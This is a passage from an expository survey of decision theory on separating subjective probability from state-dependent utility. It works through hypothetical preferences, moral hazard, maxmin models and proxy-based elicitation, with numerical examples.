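where k(x, s) is the chance that the lottery gives to prize x in state s. The utility is unique except that we can replace it with a·u + b, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for all states. The probability is unique if, in every state, the agent likes some prize better than another. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem in the 1990 paper that contains the dollar and yen example.

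The proof compares two functions. The ranking of acts gives an evaluation function w, as before, which mixes probability with utility. The ranking of prize-state lotteries gives u directly, because the lotteries state their own chances. In a non-null state s, w and u must rank all lotteries over prizes the same way, by the consistency axiom. Two utilities that agree about all lotteries can differ only in their unit and zero point, so

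w(x, s) = c(s)·u(x, s) + d(s),

with c(s) positive. The constants d(s) do not affect the ranking of acts and can be dropped. What remains is a factor c(s) for each state, with c(s) = 0 for null states, and dividing each factor by their sum gives the probabilities.

### Telling Ana, Ben and Carla apart

For Ana, Ben and Carla, w assigns 0, 2 and 6 to nothing, a meal and a ticket in both states. To measure Carla's utility, the observer gives "nothing on a wet day" the value 0 and "a ticket on a wet day" the value 1. The observer then asks her to compare "nothing on a dry day" for certain with a lottery that gives a ticket on a wet day with chance q and nothing on a wet day otherwise. She is indifferent when q is one half, because her value for nothing on a dry day, 6, is midway between her values for the lottery's two outcomes, −3 and 15. The following table shows the results of asking all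 three people similar questions.

| | Nothing, meal, ticket in rain | Nothing, meal, ticket in dry weather | Factor c for rain and dry weather | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 1/3, 1 | 0, 1/3, 1 | 6 and 6 | 6/12 = 1/2 |
| Ben | 0, 1/3, 1 | 0, 1/6, 1/2 | 6 and 12 | 6/18 = 1/3 |
| Carla | 0, 1/3, 1 | 1/2, 2/3, 1 | 6 and 12 | 6/18 = 1/3 |

For Carla, for example, going from nothing to a ticket in dry weather adds 6 to w and 1/2 to u, so the factor is 12. The meal gives the same factor, since it adds 2 to w and 1/6 to u.

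The method recovers value levels as well as value scales. Ben is indifferent between a wet day with nothing and a dry day with nothing, while Carla would give up a dry day with nothing for a wet day with an even chance of a ticket. No choice between acts could reveal this difference. The observer does not need the value levels to find the probabilities, which depend only on differences in value within each state. But the levels are part of what Carla values, and they would matter if she were deciding where to live.

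Ana's choices would also reveal her mistake. When the outcome is certain, she is indifferent between a ticket on a wet day and a ticket on a dry day, and between nothing on a wet day and nothing on a dry day. By independence, she should then be indifferent between an even chance of "ticket and rain" or "nothing and dry" and an even chance of "nothing and rain" or "ticket and dry". If she treats an even chance of rain as two thirds, she will value the first lottery at 8 and the second at 4, and her preference for the first will violate independence.

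Karni and Mongin conclude that this system, unlike the 1983 one, guarantees a unique probability. They point out that this probability can differ from the one in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem even when an agent's preferences are state-independent. This happens with Ben, whose probability for rain is one half by Anscombe and Aumann's method but one third by the prize-state lotteries. When the two differ, Karni and Mongin hold that the prize-state lotteries give the appropriate representation of the agent's beliefs.

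### States in which nothing matters

The hypothetical questions also help with null states, though they don't resolve every case. An observer cannot tell from the bets of the political expert described earlier whether the expert rules out the candidate's victory or would not care about money after it. The observer can now ask the expert to suppose that the candidate wins and say whether they would then rather have 100 euros than nothing.

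If the expert would rather have the money, it must be absent from their actual bets because they believe the candidate will lose. Baccelli calls such a state *cognitively null*, and the theorem gives it probability zero. If the expert would not care even then, the state is *conatively null*, meaning null because of the expert's values, and the expert's probability for it could be anything below 1. Further questions could still reveal how bad the expert thinks the candidate's victory would be, since prize-state lotteries measure the value level of a state even if all prizes in it are equally good.

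In a 2016 restatement of the theorem, Karni and Schmeidler include this limit in the result. They require the two rankings to agree within each state, and show that their axioms hold if and only if the agent has an expected-utility representation of this kind. The probability is unique conditional on the states in which the agent prefers some prizes to others. If two other candidates are running and the expert would still care about money if either won, the observer can learn how likely the expert thinks one is to win relative to the other.

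### Doing without lotteries as outcomes

The factors c(s) exist because the outcomes of acts are lotteries. If outcomes are simply sums of money, two utilities can rank them the same way without differing by a constant factor, as when one is the exponential of the other. Wakker shows that the 1983 consistency axiom is too weak in this setting and replaces it with a condition on the strength of preferences. If the hypothetical answers imply that, in some state, the difference between two outcomes matters at least as much as the difference between two others, the actual choices must not imply the opposite. With this condition and at least three states that matter to the agent's actual choices, the stipulated probability again yields an actual one.

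Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, extends the prize-state system to similarly general outcomes, with state-independent preferences as a special case. The hypothetical questions still use lotteries. Baccelli observes that lotteries are harder to remove from these questions than from the outcomes of acts, because their stated chances keep the agent's own beliefs out of the answers.

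### Choices that nobody can make

Nobody can actually offer Carla a choice between a wet day with a ticket and a dry day with nothing, because nobody controls the weather. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine an actual situation with such a choice, but they reply that people do sometimes choose between different chances of the same states, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. They add that critics of Savage had made the same complaint about constant acts. This second reply shows that the standard theory has a similar difficulty, but it gives an observer no reason to trust answers about choices that nobody will face.

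Karni later described these preferences more bluntly. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) applies the theorem to a person whose tastes vary with their mood. The moods are the states, and the person has to say, for example, whether they would rather hear Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood or Mozart's Requiem when depressed. Because people generally can't choose their moods, Karni and Safra write, such preferences "are hypothetical and can only be expressed verbally".

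Baccelli examines which of these preferences could correspond to choices. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success. If he compares two prize-state lotteries that both give success a chance of 50 per cent, he is in effect making an ordinary choice between acts. If both lotteries give it a chance of 90 per cent, he can say what he would choose if he were more hopeful. But if he prefers "100 euros and the operation has succeeded" to "nothing and the operation has failed", his preference does not correspond to any choice he could make, even with different beliefs. To make such a choice, he would have to be certain both that his wife had survived and that she had died. Baccelli calls such cases "impossible choices".

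Unfortunately, the probability is unique because of these comparisons. The 1983 method avoids them by using the same stipulated probability for all the options, so it could not detect Ana's slip. Baccelli cites Karni and Mongin's result to show that comparisons under a shared probability are not enough to make the agent's probability unique.

Prize-state lotteries describe only situations that could occur, though Mr Smith cannot choose between them. Some of the acts that Savage's redescribed outcomes produce, by contrast, combine a state with an outcome that contradicts it.

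In another theory, published by Peter Fishburn in 1973, the agent ranks acts conditional on different events, such as one bet given that the operation succeeds and another given that it fails. Baccelli notes that this also requires preferences across conflicting beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler object to Fishburn's assumption that, for any two mutually exclusive events, the outcomes under one are not all better than the outcomes under the other. Someone who would rather be alive with any sum of money than dead with any sum left to their heirs violates this assumption, so it rules out some of the life-insurance problems that a theory of state-dependent utility should cover.

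### How much rests on the verbal answers

An observer can test part of the agent's answers. If Ben claims to prefer a meal to a ticket on wet days but always takes the ticket when it rains, his answers violate the consistency axiom. But the axiom covers only comparisons within a state, and the probabilities depend on comparisons between states. Suppose Ben underestimates how much prizes matter to him in the rain and answers as if they mattered equally on wet and dry days. He still ranks the prizes correctly within each state and satisfies every axiom, but the observer will infer that he thinks rain has a probability of one half.

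If the method relies on what people say, the observer might as well ask Ben how likely he thinks rain is. Baccelli replies that the method still infers beliefs from preferences, some of which are ordinary choices, and that to that extent the agent is ready to act on the resulting beliefs. This is true, but Ben's actual choices can't expose his mistake, because the incorrect probability of one half, combined with the incorrect values, fits all of them just as well as the correct pair does. The method is still better than a direct question if Ben knows his values better than his beliefs, since he has to report only his values.

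In Karni and Safra's application, observers may be able to check a person's probabilities independently, because the person's probability of being in a given mood should match how often they make the choices that go with it. Karni and Safra assume that introspection and observed frequencies agree, but observers could test this by recording the person's choices on many occasions. They can't test Mr Smith's beliefs this way, because his beliefs concern a single operation.

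### Baccelli's argument that choices are not enough

Baccelli (2015) argues that these drawbacks are unavoidable when an agent has no influence over the states, because any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must then use preferences that go beyond choices. Drèze and Rustichini also suggest using hypothetical preferences when the agent can only bet on the states.

This follows from the rescaling argument for agents like the downhearted Mr Smith, whose utility depends on the state although his preferences do not. In Savage's theory, the assumption that utility is state-independent cannot even be stated as a fact about the agent. Prize-state lotteries make this possible. Utility is state-independent if, for every outcome x and any two states s and t, the agent is indifferent between "x in state s" and "x in state t". Ana is indifferent in this way, but Ben is not. The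 assumption is then a claim about the agent rather than the theorist's convention, and the agent can confirm or deny it, though only in words.

The argument about agents whose preferences visibly depend on the state is more tentative. Some theorists have tried to infer such agents' beliefs from choices alone by weakening Savage's P3 and P4. Baccelli imagines someone for whom the utility of x euros is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. This person's preferences differ so much between events that they violate even the weaker conditions. Baccelli knew of no theorem that could derive a probability from this person's choices and thought it unlikely that choices alone could solve the problem in general.

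For agents who maximise expected utility, the rescaling argument applies whether or not preferences depend on the state. So even where a weakened version of P3 and P4 picks out one probability, other probabilities fit the same choices. Baccelli concludes that economists must either give up identifying beliefs or stop restricting themselves to *revealed preference*, the doctrine that every statement about preference must correspond to one about choice. He favours dropping the restriction, because too many results in economics depend on what people believe, including those that assume several people start with the same probabilities.

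In the 2019 paper, Baccelli limits this conclusion to expected utility. Some agents who follow other decision rules can reveal their beliefs through choices alone, provided the value of an outcome in a given state does not also depend on which act produced it. Karni and Schmeidler's method requires the same condition. If the value of a ticket on a wet day depended on whether Ben had won it in a bet or received it from a randomising device, his answers about the device would not reveal the utilities behind his bets.

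## Can choices separate them if the agent influences the states or does not maximise expected utility?

So far the agent could bet on the weather but not change it. Drèze dropped this restriction in an unpublished 1958 dissertation. If an agent can make a state more or less likely, its bets show whether it wants to, which is evidence about its values that bets on states it can't influence don't provide.

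### Betting on what one can influence

Economists call this situation *moral hazard*. The term comes from insurance. A company that pays too much for a house fire gives its customers a reason to be careless, or even to start one. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, applies the term to any agent who can affect the probabilities of the states it bets on, or who believes it can. The observer sees the bets but not what the agent does to influence the result.

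Baccelli's example is a manager who bets on promotions. She decides whether to promote her own employee, so she can give that event any probability from 0 to 1. She can recommend a colleague's employee or speak against him, and so move the probability of his promotion from one half to anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. She has no influence in a third department, where she thinks one employee has an even chance of promotion.

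Let Π be the set of probability functions that the agent can bring about, and suppose that using its influence costs it nothing. Given an act f, the agent picks the probability in Π that makes f worth most. The value of f is therefore

V(f) = max Σ p(s)·u(f(s), s), taken over all p in Π.

If the agent picks the probability distribution p_f, this equals Σ p_f(s)·u(f(s), s), which is the usual formula for expected utility except that the probabilities depend on the act.

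The manager's hidden influence shows in her bets because it leads her to violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The following bets depend on whether her own employee is promoted and whether the employee in the third department is promoted. Each cell gives the prize if the employee in the third department is promoted, then the prize if not.

| Bet | If she promotes her own employee | If she does not |
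|---|---|---|
| A | 50 or 40 | 0 or 30 |
| B | 0 or 40 | 50 or 30 |
| C | 50 or 10 | 0 or 100 |
| D | 0 or 10 | 50 or 100 |

If she held A, she would promote her employee and have an even chance of 50 or 40. With B, the best she could get is an even chance of 50 or 30, so she prefers A to B. She also prefers D to C, since D lets her get an even chance of 50 or 100. But A and B differ only if the employee in the third department succeeds, and in that case A gives the same result as C, and B the same as D. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

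### Why one rescaling no longer fits every act

The rescaling that defeats Savage multiplies the probability of each state by some factor k(s) and divides the state's value scale by the same factor. When the agent has only one probability, nearly any factors will do. An agent with influence uses different probabilities for different acts, but its value scales are supposed to stay the same. The same factors must therefore work for every probability p that it uses, and in each case the new probabilities must still add up to 1:

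Σ k(s)·p(s) = 1.

Each further probability adds an equation that the factors must satisfy.

Suppose Ana can secretly seed the clouds, which raises the probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4. Before she could do this, Ben matched all her choices, because his probabilities were hers multiplied by 2/3 for rain and 4/3 for dry weather, and his value scales offset the difference. To match her choices when she seeds, he would need probabilities of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for rain and 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3 for dry weather. These add up to 5/6 rather than 1, so whatever Ben believes about seeding, some choice will now distinguish him from Ana.

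Choices can also reveal value levels when the agent influences the states. Adding b(s) to the value of everything in state s adds Σ p(s)·b(s) to the expected utility of an act. Without influence, this sum is the same for all acts and doesn't affect choices, but with influence it depends on which probabilities the agent picks for the act, so it can affect them.

For example, suppose Ben and Carla both think that seeding the clouds raises the probability of rain from 1/3 to 2/3. An observer offers them a choice between a meal only if it rains and a meal only if it is dry. Before they could seed the clouds, both were indifferent. Ben now prefers the bet on rain, because he would seed for it and it would be worth 2/3 × 6 = 4. He would not seed for the bet on dry weather, which is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2. Carla would not seed for either bet, because she likes a dry day with nothing (6) better than a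 wet day with a meal (3). Both bets are worth 5 to her, so she is still indifferent. Her fondness for dry days, which did not affect her choices before, now does.

This works only if the agent does not mind influencing the state. If Ben disliked seeding clouds, and doing so lowered his utility by 3 units, he would choose exactly as Carla does from any set of acts. An observer would need more than their choices to tell whether a reluctance to seed comes from a love of dry days or a dislike of seeding.

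In a later paper, Drèze allows actions to have costs and assumes that the observer can see them. The observer can still find value scales by looking for two bets, b and c, that make the agent indifferent between two lotteries. One lottery gives an even chance of "b with seeding" or "c without seeding", and the other an even chance of "c with seeding" or "b without seeding". Both lotteries involve the same chance of seeding, so its cost cancels out. The indifference shows that having b instead of c is worth as much with seeding as without. With enough different actions, this can hold only if having b instead of c is worth the same in every state, which gives the observer a common unit for all states.

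Few agents have so many actions open to them. Drèze describes a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. A volunteer crew makes a storm less likely to break the mast but does not affect whether there is a storm. The sailor's choices with and without a crew can therefore show how much money matters after losing the mast compared with after minor damage, but not compared with a calm crossing. Drèze needs a weather forecast to make that last comparison. The forecast changes the sailor's probability of a storm without influencing the storm itself.

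### How much influence is enough?

Baccelli gives a precise condition. It starts from an agent whose choices fit the formula Σ p_f(s)·u(f(s)), with a utility that is the same in every state, and asks whether a state-dependent utility could fit them as well. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent can use its influence at no cost, or at a cost that is always the same.
- There is a best act and a worst act, with values set to 1 and 0, so that any rival representation has to reproduce the expected utilities themselves.
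- The agent uses only finitely many probability functions, or a finite number of them characterises the whole collection.
- Each of these functions gives every state a probability above zero.
- The value of an outcome in a state does not also depend on which act produced it.

By Baccelli's proposition, no rival state-dependent representation exists if the collection contains as many *linearly independent* probability functions as there are states. Functions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

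The proof works by counting equations. With n states there are n unknown factors k(s), and each probability function gives one equation, Σ k(s)·p(s) = 1. Setting every factor to 1 always solves these equations. If n of them are independent, this is the only solution, so only the original probabilities and utility fit the agent's choices. A similar argument applies to value levels. Adding b(s) to the utility in each state s leaves choices unchanged only if Σ p(s)·b(s) is the same for every p, and with n independent probability functions this requires b(s) to be the same in every state.

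Baccelli gives two examples with three states, and the agent can bring about three probability functions in each.

| | Example that fails | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| First function | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |
| Second function | (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) | (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) |
| Third function | (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) | (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) |

In the failing example, state 3 is always three times as likely as state 1. The equations reduce to k₂ = 1 and k₁ + 3k₃ = 4, which have many solutions. For example, factors of 2, 1 and 2/3 change the three functions to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), and value scales of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 offset the change. The choices fix the probability of state 2, since k₂ must be 1, but not how the rest is divided between states 1 and 3. An observer would learn even less from an agent who maximises expected utility with a single probability function.

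For the passing example, clearing the fractions gives

k₁ + 2k₂ + 3k₃ = 6,
5k₁ + k₂ + 2k₃ = 8,
3k₁ + k₂ + 6k₃ = 10.

The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = k₃ = 1, so the choices rule out every rival.

Drèze and Rustichini claimed that identification succeeds if and only if the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. In the paper on moral hazard, Baccelli shows this is partly wrong, using a case in which two states are always equally likely. The failing example above is also a counterexample, because all three probabilities vary but two of them vary in step.

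### Influence that leaves no trace

The proposition takes the collection of probability functions as given, but an observer has to recover it from choices. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, argues that this is a serious gap and gives a counterexample with two states. An agent values each act by its expected payoff, using the probabilities (1/2, 1/2) for every act except the one that pays zero in both states, for which it uses (1, 0). These two probability functions are linearly independent. But the act that pays zero is worth zero under any probabilities, so the agent chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, and the old rescaling applies.

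The counterexample violates Baccelli's assumption that every probability is above zero, but it would work just as well with (2/3, 1/3) in place of (1, 0). Baccelli's algebra is correct for a fixed collection of functions, but it identifies the agent's beliefs only if every function that it counts affects the agent's choices.

Mononen finds the same gap in Drèze's theorem. Suppose Mr Smith could lower his wife's chance of surviving from one half to anything he liked, but no prize on offer would make her death as good for him as her survival. He would never use this power, so the only probability that matters to his choices is one half. An observer who sees only those choices learns no more than if he had no such power.

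Even when identification succeeds, Baccelli doubts that it gives the observer what they wanted, because the functions in Π describe what the agent expects given its own interference. An observer might learn that the manager can give her colleague's employee any chance from one quarter to three quarters, yet still not know what chance she thinks he would have without her interference. In the example it is one half, but a manager with a different view of the employee could have the same range. Someone who wants to use her opinion in their own decision needs that number, and Baccelli knows of no principled way to extract it when her actions are hidden. Drèze and Rustichini concede that the approach is no use for states outside the agent's influence, such as the weather.

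### Agents who judge acts by the worst case

The algebra requires only that probabilities vary between acts, whether or not the agent influences the states. Baccelli points out that most alternatives to expected utility have this feature.

The best known of these is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. It describes an agent who does not have enough information to settle on one probability, a predicament that economists call *ambiguity*. The agent has a set Π of probabilities and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

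W(f) = min Σ p(s)·u(f(s), s), taken over all p in Π.

If p_f is now the probability in Π that is worst for f, the value of f is again Σ p_f(s)·u(f(s), s). Baccelli's proposition applies as before, even if nobody influences the states. Baccelli therefore rejects the common views that the problem of state-dependent utility is equally bad for every model of belief and that choices can reveal beliefs only under moral hazard.

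The manager's formula differs from this one only in using the best case instead of the worst. An optimist who has no influence but assumes that the most favourable probability in Π is correct would make the same bets as the manager, so an observer who sees only bets cannot tell whether an agent has influence or is just optimistic.

To illustrate the method, suppose the downhearted Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. He thinks her chance of surviving the operation is between 1/3 and 2/3, and he judges each bet by whichever chance in that range is worst for it. He is then indifferent between getting 100 euros only if she dies and getting 25 euros either way. The observer next replaces each option with an even chance of getting that option or a third act, which is the same in both cases.

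| Option | On its own | Mixed with 50 euros in either case | Mixed with 50 euros if she lives and 100 if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros if she dies | 16.7 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| 25 euros in either case | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

The bet on her death, for example, has a utility of 0 if she lives and 50 if she dies. In the worst case, her chance of living is 2/3, so the bet's expected utility is 1/3 × 50 = 16.7. Mixing in 50 euros for certain breaks his indifference because the money is worth 50 to him if she lives but only 25 if she dies, so it offsets some of the risk in one option but not in the other. The act in the last column is worth 50 to him whether she lives or dies, so mixing it in offsets no risk and leaves him indifferent.

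Mononen calls an act *crisp* if mixing it into any two options never changes the preference between them. If an observer finds that 50 euros if Mr Smith's wife lives and 100 if she dies is a crisp act, the two outcomes are worth the same to him. A second crisp act, such as 25 euros if she lives and 50 if she dies, shows how the scales of value in the two states compare. Once the observer knows the values, they can use ordinary bets to find Mr Smith's range of probabilities, from 1/3 to 2/3.

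The same test is useless for an agent who maximises expected utility, because such an agent satisfies independence and so every act is crisp.

### How far identification extends

Mononen proves a general result for a family of models that includes maxmin expected utility. An agent in this family may have several sets of probabilities. For each act, it finds the worst case within each set and judges the act by the best of these results, so it can be both cautious and optimistic. The agent's choices identify its utility, up to a common unit and zero point, and the range of its probabilities if and only if its uncertainty is *full-dimensional*. This means that no fixed relation holds across all its probabilities, such as one state always being three times as likely as another. To avoid the problem with unused probabilities, Mononen considers only the smallest range that fits the choices.

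The condition fails for any agent that gives some event an exact probability, even if it is uncertain about everything else. If Mr Smith were sure that the chance of rain was one half but unsure about the operation, his choices could not show whether money matters more to him on wet days than on dry ones. The rescalings that remain are again those satisfying Σ k(s)·p(s) = 1 for every p in the range.

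Mononen's result is weaker for a wider family of models, in which the agent takes some probabilities more seriously than others. The formula adds a penalty c(p) to the expected utility under each probability p, so an implausible p is less likely to count as the worst case. Choices still identify the probabilities and value scales, but not the value levels, because a change in the penalties can cancel a change in the levels. The cost of seeding clouds made Ben and Carla indistinguishable in the same way.

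Economists have also studied *rank-dependent* utility, in which the weight of a state depends on how good its outcome is compared with the act's other outcomes. Chew and Wang (2020), in *On the robustness of indeterminacy in subjective probability*, give a two-state example in which, by Mononen's account, choices identify the state-dependent version of this model. But Karni (2020), in *On the indeterminacy of the representation of beliefs by probabilities*, finds that if the probabilities themselves may depend on the ranking, choices identify neither the probabilities nor the utilities, so giving up expected utility is not enough to separate them.

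Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, separates beliefs from tastes for agents who are averse to uncertainty and may be imprecise about both. Mononen reports that Hill assumes the best and worst acts each have the same utility in every state. Hill's observer therefore starts with two fixed reference points, which Mononen's observer has to find from choices.

The range of probabilities in these models may describe more than the agent's beliefs. Baccelli notes that a set of probabilities inferred from choices seems to combine what the agent believes with how much it dislikes uncertainty. For example, a cautious person with fairly definite views and a bolder person with vague ones might both act on a range from 1/3 to 2/3. In that case, the observer has separated belief from the value of outcomes but still can't tell it apart from caution.

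### What must not vary between acts

All these results assume that an outcome's value in a given state does not depend on which act produced it. Without this assumption, the observer can apply the original rescaling to each act separately, with different factors, and the choices again do not determine the probabilities. Baccelli considers the assumption weaker than Savage's but similar in character, since the observer has to make it before looking at the choices. Baccelli therefore claims only a partial solution.

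How plausible the assumption is depends on the agent. Baccelli sees no clear interpretation of a utility that depends on the state in a way specific to the act, but disappointment seems to provide one. Someone may enjoy winning fifty euros on a wet day less if the same bet would have paid a thousand on a dry one. Moral hazard is a more common reason to doubt the assumption. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli points out that people usually influence events through effort, and that how much effort they make depends on what they stand to gain. A manager who works late to raise profits may value her bonus just as much, but her utility under that contract has to include the late nights. Baccelli also notes there that changes in probability and utility from act to act can cancel out, so someone whose beliefs and values both shift with every bet may still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

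If we accept the assumption, then oddly, the agents whose beliefs choices cannot reveal are those who maximise expected utility, which many theorists regard as the standard of rational choice. Such an agent has a single probability and adds up the contributions of the states, so it never has to consider whether it would be better off in one state than in another. A maxmin agent has to make that comparison to identify its worst case, and an agent that can influence the states has to make it to decide which state to bring about.

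Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case" because a small departure from expected utility is enough to restore identification. But a small departure also provides only weak evidence. If Mr Smith's range ran from 0.49 to 0.51, he would be indifferent between 100 euros if his wife dies and about 33 euros in either case. Mixing both options with 50 euros for certain would then separate them by only 0.25 units of utility, compared with 4.2 in the table. An observer could easily mistake such a small difference for an error.

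## Can evidence about the states separate them?

Ben maximises expected utility and cannot influence the weather. If he reads a barometer before he bets on rain, an observer can watch how his bets change with the reading. But the observer learns no more about Ben's earlier beliefs from these changes alone than from watching him learn that an event is true.

### Why updating alone does not help

Let e be a signal, such as a fall in the barometer. Its *likelihood*, l(e|s), is the probability of receiving e if the state is s. An agent who starts with probability p expects the signal with probability

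P(e) = Σ p(s)·l(e|s).

By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability for state s after receiving e is p(s)·l(e|s)/P(e). The expected utility of an act f is then

[1/P(e)]·Σ p(s)·l(e|s)·u(f(s), s).

Now take a rival pair (q, v) that comes from the original rescaling, leaving value levels aside for the moment. The rescaling keeps p(s)·u(x, s) equal to q(s)·v(x, s). If we multiply both by the likelihood, we get

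p(s)·l(e|s)·u(x, s) = q(s)·l(e|s)·v(x, s).

The sums over states are therefore equal for every act. The two pairs differ only in the number we divide by, the probability each gives to the signal. Within each pair, that number is positive and the same for all acts, so it does not affect their ranking. A difference in value levels would not affect the ranking either, because it would add the same amount to every act. So the two pairs predict the same choices after every signal.

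Suppose the barometer falls on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. When it falls, Ana's probability for rain rises from 1/2 to 4/5 and Ben's from 1/3 to 2/3. A ticket that Ana receives only if it rains is now worth 4/5 × 12 = 9.6 to her, and a meal she receives whether or not it rains is worth 4. For Ben the figures are 12 and 5. All his expected utilities are 1.25 times hers, so they still make the same choices.

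The observer also cannot separate them by asking what they would give up to read the barometer. Suppose each can choose between a bet that gives a ticket if it rains and one that gives a ticket if it is dry. Without the barometer, the better bet is worth 6 to both. With it, they would bet on rain if the barometer fell and on dry weather otherwise, which is worth 9.6 to both.

Ana expects the barometer to fall on half of all days and Ben expects it to fall on 40 per cent, but a bet on the barometer does not reveal this disagreement. A ticket that pays if the barometer falls is worth 6 to each of them. Ben thinks a fall is less likely, but he knows that it usually comes with rain, when he cares more about prizes.

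Bayesian statisticians would like priors to have a basis in behaviour. Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Savage's probabilities do not provide that basis, because their uniqueness does not come from choices.

### Using a signal whose probability is known

If the observer knew from another source how likely Ben thinks a fall is, the problem would be easy to solve. Bets can reveal the likelihoods. The observer offers Ben one ticket that pays if it rains and the barometer falls, and another that pays if it rains and the barometer does not fall. Both pay only on wet days, so his value scale for rain affects them equally, and his choices show that he thinks the first four times as likely as the second. Similar bets for dry days give a likelihood of 20 per cent. If Ben expects a fall with probability 0.4, his probability for rain, p, must satisfy

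0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4,

so p is 1/3.

Tsakas turns this idea into a general method, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026. The observer looks for a *proxy*, a second uncertain matter that is connected with the states but that the agent does not care about in itself. A proxy must meet four conditions:

- **No stakes given the state.** Once the agent knows the state, the value of a prize no longer depends on the proxy.
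- **An uninformative event.** Some event concerning the proxy would leave the agent with exactly the beliefs about the states that the observer wants to discover.
- **A known overall probability.** There is an objective probability for each value of the proxy, and the agent accepts it.
- **Linear independence.** The agent has one probability function for the proxy given each state, and these functions are linearly independent. With two states, this just means that they differ.

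The last condition resembles Baccelli's condition for agents who influence the states. Both are meant to provide enough independent equations. The proxy must have at least as many possible values as there are states.

### The wife's belief about her husband's recovery

Tsakas applies the method to the woman whose husband is paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference about the insurance would mean she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery.

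The husband now enters a trial of a promising drug. He has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife knows these chances but not which he received. Tsakas assumes the husband does not know he is in the trial, so the placebo cannot affect his health by raising his hopes. The proxy is whether he received the drug. Receiving the placebo is the uninformative event because it leaves his wife's original belief unchanged.

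The observer asks her two questions. If he recovers, how likely is it that he received the drug? She says 0.80. If he stays paralysed, how likely is it? She says 0.40. Let r be her probability that he will recover, given that the trial is under way. Her overall probability that he received the drug must be 0.50, so

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50,

which gives r = 0.25. Multiplying this by her two answers gives her probability for each combination.

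| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If he received the placebo, her probability that he recovers is 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent. This matches what she believed before the trial, not the 90 per cent that the observer inferred from the insurance.

The insurance now reveals how much she values money. If she buys it, she has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000 dollars with her husband well, and a 90 per cent chance of gaining 90,000 with him paralysed. Let a dollar be worth a to her in the first case and b in the second. Her indifference means that

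0.10 × 10,000 × a = 0.90 × 90,000 × b,

so a = 81b. Money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

The insurance choice must be one she made before the trial, or one about an offer that applies only if he received the placebo. Once the trial is under way, she gives recovery a probability of 25 per cent and would pay at most about 3,570 dollars for the same cover.

In an earlier draft, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), the same wife has more faith in the drug. Her answers amount to 0.875 and 0.25. They imply that she believes the drug would give her husband a 70 per cent chance of recovery, compared with 40 per cent in the published example, but her original belief again comes out at 10 per cent. The observer doesn't need to know in advance how effective she thinks the drug is.

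### Why the observer does not ask about recovery directly

Experimenters often pay people for accurate probability reports. A *quadratic scoring rule*, for example, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. If the wife cares only about her expected payment in dollars, she does best by reporting her true belief.

But dollars are worth more to her if her husband recovers, so she does better with a report that pays well in that case. The odds she should report are her true odds multiplied by the ratio of the value scales. Her true odds of recovery are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 81, so she reports odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

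In the 2022 draft, Tsakas imagines that a leading expert studies everything the wife has seen and gives her husband a 10 per cent chance. An experimenter who compared this with her report of 90 per cent would probably conclude that hope had distorted her judgement, when in fact she agrees with the expert. Psychologists and economists report that people overestimate their own abilities and the chances of their favoured candidates. Tsakas suggests that some of this apparent wishful thinking may be measurement error, and the proxy could show how much.

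The same scoring rule works for the two questions about the drug. She is paid for the first answer only if her husband recovers, and for the second only if he does not. Within each case, she values every dollar on the same scale, so she has no reason to misstate her answer.

These questions concern bets that somebody could actually pay out, unlike prize-state lotteries. The method also works for facts that are already settled, such as whether a patient has a disease, even though an agent can't influence them.

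### What choices can test and what the observer must assume

Choices can test linear independence by showing whether the wife's two answers differ, provided that she has no stake in the drug once her husband's health is fixed. Tsakas treats the other three conditions as assumptions that choices cannot confirm.

Choices can sometimes refute these assumptions. If the wife ranked lotteries over money differently depending on whether her recovered husband had taken the drug, she would have a stake in the drug. If both her answers were above 0.50, no value of r could bring the average down to 0.50, so at least one assumption would be false. Tsakas's third theorem lists the conditions on preferences under which some probability and utility meet all the requirements for a proxy. Even when such a pair exists, it may not describe the agent's actual beliefs and values.

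The reason is that "recovers with the drug" and "recovers with the placebo" are states in Savage's sense, so we can rescale their values like any others. Suppose the drug would leave a recovered husband too tired to travel, so money would be worth half as much to his wife as it would if he had recovered on the placebo. She would still rank all sums and lotteries the same way, but her first answer under a scoring rule would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. The observer would then calculate that she originally gave him a 25 per cent chance of recovery, when she actually gave him 10 per cent.

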